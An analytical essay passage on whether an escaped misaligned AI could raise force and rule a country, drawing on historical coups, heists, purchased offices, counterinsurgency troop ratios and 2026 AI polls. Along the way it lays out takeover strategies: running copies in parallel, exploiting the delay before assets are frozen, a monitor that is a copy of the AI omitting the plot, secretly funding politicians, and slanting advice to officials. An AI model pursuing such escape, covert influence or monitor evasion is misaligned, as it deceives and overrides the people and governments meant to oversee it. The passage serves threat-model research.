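Speeding up one part of a process can save no more than the time that part takes, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. In a 24-month build-up where thinking accounts for 30% of the time, or 7.2 months, making the thinking ten times faster cuts the total to about 17.5 months. Making it 100 times faster cuts the thinking to about two days but adds little to the overall saving, because the other 16.8 months remain and the total is still about 17 months. Even infinitely fast thinking could not bring the total below 16.8 months.

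The remaining months go to tasks like shipping equipment, training recruits and waiting for a seller to answer, which is when outsiders are most likely to notice something. Planning attracts very little notice, so removing it shortens the plot more than it reduces the risk of exposure. In the table, a plot has a 1% chance of exposure in each month of planning and a 5% chance in each month of hiring and buying, unless otherwise noted in the row.

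| How the work proceeds | Planning | Hiring and buying | Chance of staying secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| At human speed | 7.2 months | 16.8 months | 39% |
| Thinking is 100 times faster | 2 days | 16.8 months | 42% |
| Copies also do twice as many physical steps at once | 2 days | 8.4 months | 65% |
| The same, but the extra activity doubles the monthly risk | 2 days | 8.4 months | 41% |

An AI therefore gains more from having many copies than from thinking quickly. While one copy negotiates for a building, others can interview guards and order equipment. Mann had to deal with most of his partners himself, often by flying to meet them. But the last row shows how easily the AI could lose this advantage. Seventy job offers in a week are much easier to notice than seventy in a year, and some steps have to wait for others, since soldiers must be hired before they can be trained.

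These figures assume the AI follows roughly the plan a capable human would. A vastly more capable AI might find a plan that needs hardly any physical work, and then f would be close to 1 and the limit would mostly disappear.

Speed can decide the outcome when the whole task happens on computers, such as moving money. To freeze assets, an official must notice a transfer, get authority to act and reach the right bank or token issuer. This takes even quick officials hours, while a transfer can take seconds.

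Thieves have exploited this gap without AI. In February 2016 hackers used the systems of Bangladesh's central bank to order transfers of nearly $1 billion from its account in New York. They sent the orders on a Thursday night, just before the Bangladeshi weekend. New York's weekend followed, then a public holiday in the Philippines, where much of the money was going. Banks stopped most of the orders, but $81 million reached Manila, and most of it disappeared through casinos before anyone froze it. An AI could watch for such gaps in every country at once, without breaks.

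Speed gives an AI only a limited edge in trading. Specialised firms already run simple programs that react in millionths of a second, while a language model takes seconds to write a reply. But the AI would have an advantage over human analysts, who may need a day to read what it can read in a minute. Fast trading also makes errors expensive. In August 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost about $440 million in 45 minutes.

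A government would struggle to seize money that an AI moves every few minutes, but the AI can't keep moving money it has spent. Guards need their wages in accounts they can use, and any building the AI pays for stays in one place.

### Governments and rival firms that also have AI

Police forces, banks, intelligence agencies and competing companies can also use AI to think fast, often with newer models than an AI that escaped a year or two ago. This may restore the balance that defeated Mann, or it may only make everything happen faster on both sides.

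The same formula applies to the government's work. In the invented example below, a build-up takes 24 months, including 7.2 of thinking. The government needs 16 months to detect it, including 12 of searching through records, and then six months to respond, including three of deciding what to do. AI makes the thinking, searching and deciding 100 times faster. The example illustrates what determines whether the government responds in time.

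| Who uses AI | Build-up | Detection and response | Who is ready first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 24 months | 22 months | The government, by 2 months |
| Only the buyer of force | 17 months | 22 months | The buyer, by 5 months |
| Both | 17 months | 7 months | The government, by 10 months |

When both sides have AI, a government is better able to stop someone from building an armed force than it was before AI existed. Investigators spend most of their time reading and comparing records, which AI makes much faster, while someone building an armed force spends most of it on physical work, which AI speeds up less. The government is worse off when the AI is moving money, because the AI can do the whole job at computer speed while the response may have to wait for a judge. A government could narrow that gap by letting banks automatically hold suspicious transfers for a day, but this would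 also delay many legitimate payments.

So rivals with AI probably restrain an AI that tries to buy soldiers, as long as people act on what the government's AI finds. In the last row of the table, officials who hesitated for ten months after the alarm would lose their whole lead. Hesitation can be reasonable, because most alarms are false. Imagine a system that checks a million companies, ten of which secretly work for a misaligned AI. If it catches 90% of those ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it produces nine correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Investigators would have to look into more than 1,100 companies for each one that was working for the AI.

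More AI can also help with this by examining each flagged company in detail. That works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If both use the same model, they could make the same mistake and let the same company through twice. If the government's monitor is a copy of the misaligned AI, it might recognise the plot and leave it out of its report.

Some people expect competing AIs to keep a misaligned one in check, because most of the AIs would be doing honest business and their owners would lose by letting one steal or take over. This argument is most convincing if many different developers built the AIs. If three or four models do most of the world's work, a model with a hidden aim would already be running in a large share of the firms that were supposed to notice it.

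Rival firms also have mixed motives. A bank that loses money to an AI will report the theft, but a trading firm that notices a strangely successful competitor may prefer to copy its trades. An AI developer may hope to buy the escaped weights. Even honest firms may stay quiet if a report would scare their customers, since they would bear the embarrassment alone but share the benefit of stopping the AI with everyone.

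Governments will have unequal access to AI, and an AI looking for a country to seize could choose one with a slower government. Mann's backers also chose a small country, which by its own account had few soldiers on the island where its capital stands. Its police didn't uncover the plot in time, but a warning from Angola and the arrests in Zimbabwe saved it. A country without good AI may therefore be reasonably safe if its neighbours have it and are willing to share what they find. But Britain had a report of the plot five weeks before the arrests and didn't share it, because it had promised another government to keep it confidential.

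## Ruling people who do not accept the ruler

Simon Mann's plot needed a local politician to serve as president, because seventy foreign soldiers could seize a palace but couldn't make the country's clerks, police and taxpayers obey them. An AI that raised a force before any government could stop it would have the same problem as soon as it took power. Its new subjects might also doubt that a machine can hold office.

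### Two offices that money bought

On 28 March 193 the Praetorian Guard, the soldiers who protected the Roman emperor, murdered the emperor Pertinax and put his office up for sale. According to Cassius Dio, a historian who was then a senator in Rome, Pertinax's father-in-law bid from inside the Guard's camp while Didius Julianus, a rich senator and former provincial governor, shouted his bids from outside. Julianus won with a bid of 25,000 sesterces for each soldier, several years' pay.

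The Senate confirmed Julianus that evening. The next day a crowd shouted that he had stolen the empire, and when he offered them money, they shouted that they would not take it. In the provinces, three governors with three legions each had at least as much reason to replace him as to obey him. One of them, Septimius Severus, marched from the Danube to Rome with almost no opposition. He promised the guardsmen safety if they gave up Pertinax's killers, and they did. The Senate then condemned Julianus, and a soldier killed him after 66 days as emperor.

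New emperors normally paid the Guard. Claudius gave each guardsman 15,000 sesterces in 41, and Marcus Aurelius, one of the most admired emperors, gave 20,000 in 161. But Marcus had been the previous emperor's adopted son and heir for 23 years, so his payment confirmed a succession that governors and senators already expected. Julianus had nothing but the payment to support his claim. Severus took the throne by force but also justified his rule, first by claiming to avenge Pertinax and later by declaring himself the son of Marcus Aurelius. His family held power, with one short break, until 235.

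Pablo Escobar held a much smaller office. In 1982 he was elected to Colombia's Congress as an alternate, who sits when the main representative is away. The position gave him immunity from prosecution. He was popular in the poor districts of Medellín, where he had paid for houses and football pitches, but other politicians could work with him only as long as they could ignore where his money came from.

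Rodrigo Lara Bonilla, who became justice minister in August 1983, made that impossible by denouncing drug money in politics. Escobar's side tried to discredit Lara with a cheque that another trafficker had written to his campaign. Then the newspaper *El Espectador* reprinted its report of Escobar's 1976 arrest for cocaine smuggling. Congress lifted Escobar's immunity that October, and he soon gave up politics. Gunmen from his cartel killed Lara the following April.

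Without public office, Escobar had to deal with officials one at a time. Colombians call his method *plata o plomo*, silver or lead, meaning that a judge could take a bribe or be killed. It sometimes worked on a large scale. After years of bombings and kidnappings, an assembly writing a new constitution banned the extradition of Colombians in June 1991, and Escobar surrendered the same day. But the concession did not make anyone obey him afterward, and after he escaped from his prison in 1992, the police hunted him down and killed him.

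### Why accepted rulers pay less

When people accept a government, most of them pay their taxes, report burglaries, and follow court orders without being forced to, so the government can use its force on the few who refuse. Suppose the police can deal with 50,000 tax evaders a year. They can deal with everyone who refuses to pay if only 50,000 people do, but if a million refuse, each has a 5% chance of facing the police that year, and refusing becomes fairly safe. A ruler therefore needs much less force when people expect each other to obey.

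In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, head of the German government. Civil servants refused to carry out his orders, the central bank refused to pay him, and millions of workers went on strike. Kapp gave up after four days, even though he had soldiers and held the capital.

The East India Company avoided Kapp's problem by taking over an office that people already obeyed. It defeated the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II, and his allies in 1764, and the next year he granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. The emperor had little power left, but the tax system still ran in his name. Local landholders called *zamindars* already knew who owed what, and they kept collecting. For several years the Company left the existing Indian officials in charge.

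Few Bengalis can have liked the new arrangement. A famine in 1769 and 1770 killed somewhere between one and ten million people, and the Company kept demanding revenue throughout. Even so, it governed with few troops for the size of the population. In 1857 it had about 280,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, for well over 150 million people, or fewer than two per 1,000.

The 1857 rebellion began among the East India Company's Indian soldiers. The first regiments to mutiny went to Delhi and proclaimed the elderly Mughal emperor their leader, which suggests that a century of Company government had not replaced the older authority. The Company won with a great deal of help from the British state, but Parliament then abolished its rule. The Crown took over in 1858 and governed India for another 89 years without asking Indians for their consent. The acceptance a ruler needs can be grudging, as long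 as it makes people normally obey.

### The price of ruling by force

James Quinlivan, a military analyst, collected figures on how many soldiers and police governments have used to keep order. In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), he argues that the size of the force needed depends more on the size of the population than on the number of rebels, because most of the force has to protect and watch ordinary people. The table applies some of his ratios to an imaginary country of 10 million people, assuming each member of the force costs $20,000 a year.

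| Case | Security forces per 1,000 people | Force for 10 million people | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police in the United States | 2.3 | 23,000 | $0.46 billion |
| Indian campaign in Punjab, 1990s | 5.7 | 57,000 | $1.1 billion |
| US intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 66,000 | $1.3 billion |
| Malaya in 1952, and Northern Ireland | About 20 | 200,000 | $4 billion |

A common rule of thumb, 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants, comes from the last row. If the imaginary country produces $3,000 per person, its economy is worth $30 billion a year. A government that collects 15% of that has $4.5 billion, and the force would take nearly all of it. If resentful taxpayers paid only 10%, the ruler would be a billion dollars short before paying for anything else. Local soldiers in such a country might accept less than $20,000, though they would want extra for serving a ruler who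 might not last.

Foreign soldiers would also need time at home. Quinlivan calculates that if a third of an army is deployed at any time, on six-month tours, each soldier gets 12 months between tours. Keeping 200,000 soldiers deployed this way takes an army of 600,000.

These numbers give only a rough idea of scale. Quinlivan calls his cases suggestive, and some of the forces he counted did not succeed. The rule of 20 also rests on questionable assumptions, as McGrath shows in *Troop Density*, a study of seven earlier operations. In *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2011), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman tested the rule on 171 campaigns since the First World War. He found that more troops per inhabitant went with a modestly better chance of success, but he found no level at which success became likely and no special support for 20 per 1,000. So spending the full $4 billion a year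 would not guarantee an unwanted ruler success, and a quarter of that might be enough.

Either sum is much larger than what an escaped AI could plausibly raise at the start. The earlier estimate was that selling the stolen weights of a model that cost $1 billion to train would raise $50 million to $750 million. That would pay a force of 200,000 for five to 68 days.

Copies of the AI could replace part of the force, because much of its work is finding out who is planning what. Suppose each of the 10 million people writes and receives 5,000 tokens of messages a day. Reading everything would take 50 billion tokens a day, about 1.4 times the rate at which OpenAI's 10,000 agents used tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem. A large developer could manage that. The two million hijacked devices in Anthropic's estimate would need about 11 days to read one day's messages, or somewhat less, since models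 read faster than they write.

This would give an AI information that unpopular rulers have always struggled to get, if it could also read the messages, many of which are encrypted. Even if the AI learned that a man in a mountain village had hidden a rifle, someone would still have to go and take it from him, and the villagers would soon learn to say less on the phone.

### Public attitudes to AI in late 2026

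Polls give some idea of how willing Americans would be, at first, to accept an AI as their ruler. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 American adults in late September, and 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure that AI stays under human control, and most Democrats and most Republicans agreed on this (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

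*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five polls about AI that used random samples, because a single poll can mislead if its wording is odd. In all five, more Americans viewed AI negatively than positively. In the Pew Research Center's poll, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021.

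A poll's wording has a large effect on how alarmed people seem. In a September poll that Roser also cites, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll in which only 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from AI. The same poll found that 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI.

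In Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more likely to be excited about products that use AI and to think its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, while people in Europe and North America were more likely to be nervous. An AI that could choose where to seek power might take this into account, but liking AI products does not mean accepting an AI as a ruler.

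### Attachment, advice and an AI minister

Some people have grown fond of particular models. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained, some describing the older model as a friend, that the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026 despite new protests. People who depend on an AI emotionally would be natural early supporters of an AI ruler, but they seem to be a minority. One in ten American adults had used a chatbot for emotional support, according to a February 2026 survey in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), and many of them presumably felt no loyalty to it.

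Reliance on AI for advice is probably more important. In the AP-NORC poll, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue before the November elections, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. Politicians also ask AI for advice. Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, said in August 2025 that he often asked AI tools for a second opinion, and critics objected that nobody had voted for ChatGPT.

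Albania has gone further than any other country in giving an AI an official title. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, made Diella, a chatbot that helped citizens use government websites, "minister of state for artificial intelligence" and gave it a role in awarding public contracts. The point was to have a minister whom nobody could bribe. A year later Diella still had no staff or budget of its own, and its role in public contracts was unclear, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). Prosecutors were investigating whether officials at the agency that built and runs Diella had rigged contracts, though they had found no sign that anyone used Diella to do so.

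Opposition politicians asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike down the appointment. The court decided that it had no jurisdiction, so it did not rule on whether the appointment was lawful. But ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* reports that the court said in its reasoning that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. Diella is thus a minister whom no official has to obey, roughly the opposite of the Company in 1765, which could collect the taxes of Bengal without holding any grand title.

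### What the polls leave out

People can dislike AI in general and still do what a particular AI tells them. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* reports a University of Pennsylvania survey in which only 17% of Americans expected AI to be good for the country over the next ten years, but 67% had used it at least a few times in the previous month. Gault's *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (2026) reports Gallup's finding that fear tended to be higher in wealthy countries with many daily users. Similarly, most people who dislike their government still pay their taxes. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither American party to handle AI well, but presumably nearly all of them would still obey a law on AI that either party passed.

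Cormier and colleagues at the University of Manitoba tested obedience more directly in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013). They had 27 people rename computer files by hand, a job designed to be very dull, and told them they could leave whenever they liked. If participants tried to stop, the human or robot in charge urged them to go on. After 80 minutes, 12 of the 14 people supervised by a human were still working, compared with 6 of the 13 supervised by a small humanoid robot. Those who obeyed the robot may really have been obeying the university, which had put it in charge. An AI might benefit in the same way if it took over a country's existing offices, but not if it declared itself ruler.

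The polls are even less informative about an AI that hides. If a tax demand comes from the usual office, the recipient has no reason to ask whether an AI decided the amount. The AI can't hide forever, though, and its discovery would shock a public that overwhelmingly wants humans in control. An AI that proved useful in the open would have more time to win people over. Polls taken in advance can't show whether people would then let it make decisions they can't reverse.

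### Ruling through a human politician

An AI could leave the office to a human whom people already accept. The Company did this in Bengal before 1765. It made Mir Jafar the ruler in 1757 and replaced him with Mir Qasim in 1760. When Mir Qasim turned against it, the Company defeated him in battle and put Mir Jafar back. It could risk using an unreliable puppet because its own army could remove him.

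Buyers without an army have done worse. In 1994 the Cali cartel, Escobar's main rival, put about $6 million into Ernesto Samper's campaign for president of Colombia. He won, but recordings of the cartel's leaders discussing the money became public within days. Samper denied knowing about the money, but the United States was watching him closely and he had strong reason to look tough. By August 1995 his government had arrested the two brothers who led the cartel.

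The AI would be in the cartel's position. A front person can steal the property he holds for the AI, but a president commands the police and can use them against it. Suppose a politician has a 50% chance of re-election on his own and 70% with the AI's secret help. If there is a 10% chance that voters find out, and he certainly loses if they do, his chance with the help is 0.9 × 70% = 63%, which is still better than 50%. Now suppose he could raise his chance to 60% by exposing the AI himself and taking credit for it. He stays loyal because 63% is higher. If the risk of discovery rises to 20%, his chance with the AI falls to 56%, and he does better to betray it.

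The AI could threaten to publish proof of what the politician it backed had accepted, but carrying out the threat would expose the AI and remove that politician from office. It could back several politicians to avoid depending on any one of them, but then more people would know about it. Its best protection is probably to be hard to replace. A president who relies on it every day for speeches, budgets and intelligence would lose a lot by turning it in, unless another company's model could do the same work, which is usually the case at present.

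A roughly human-level AI can write, plan and raise money, which is most of what it takes to recruit a politician, but it can't punish him safely. A model still under its developer's control might not need to recruit anyone. If thousands of officials already ask it for advice, slightly slanted answers could influence a government without a bribe or a secret meeting. This influence would be hard to trace to a motive. It would also be limited, because officials can ignore the advice or compare it with another model's, and a slant strong enough to bring the AI real power would be easier to notice.

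### Doing without the population

A ruler needs people's acceptance mainly because he needs their work and taxes, and some rulers need these less than others. Equatorial Guinea's president, whom Mann failed to overthrow, has been in power since 1979. Since the 1990s, most of his government's money has come from oil, which a few foreign companies can pump with a small workforce. He still needs soldiers and officials, but he can pay them without taxing many farmers.

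An AI could go much further if machines did all the work. A strike like the one that defeated Kapp would be useless, because the AI would lose nothing when people stayed at home. But the AI would have to control machines that can generate power, mine metal, make chips and repair one another, along with the factories that supply them. The most advanced machines for printing chips each have more than 100,000 parts, from suppliers in many countries. Robots that could not load a dishwasher in November 2026 are a long way from running such an industry, and a human-level AI could not close that gap by thinking alone.

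A misaligned AI could try to hide and survive on a stockpile for a while, but it wouldn't be ruling anyone. At the fault rate Meta reported for its 16,384 chips, about 9% of chips would have a fault in a year. If every fault were permanent and nobody replaced anything, half the chips would have failed in about seven and a half years. Restarting would save some of them, but the cooling and power equipment would probably fail sooner.

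People the AI has no use for could still cut power lines and burn warehouses, so the AI would have to guard its sites even if it let the rest of the country govern itself. Quinlivan considers a similar approach, in which an army secures a country one area at a time, and warns that the first areas would already be very large. At 20 troops per 1,000 people, a city of one million would need 20,000 troops, costing $400 million a year. An isolated site with few neighbours would need far fewer, but it would be further from the technicians and spare parts that the AI still needs.

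An AI vastly more capable than humans might design machines that make it practical to replace human workers. An AI of roughly human ability would have to wait for people to build such machines, and until then it would depend on the workers it hoped to replace. Like guards who expect robots to replace them, those workers would have little reason to stay loyal, and they could strike while the AI still needed them.
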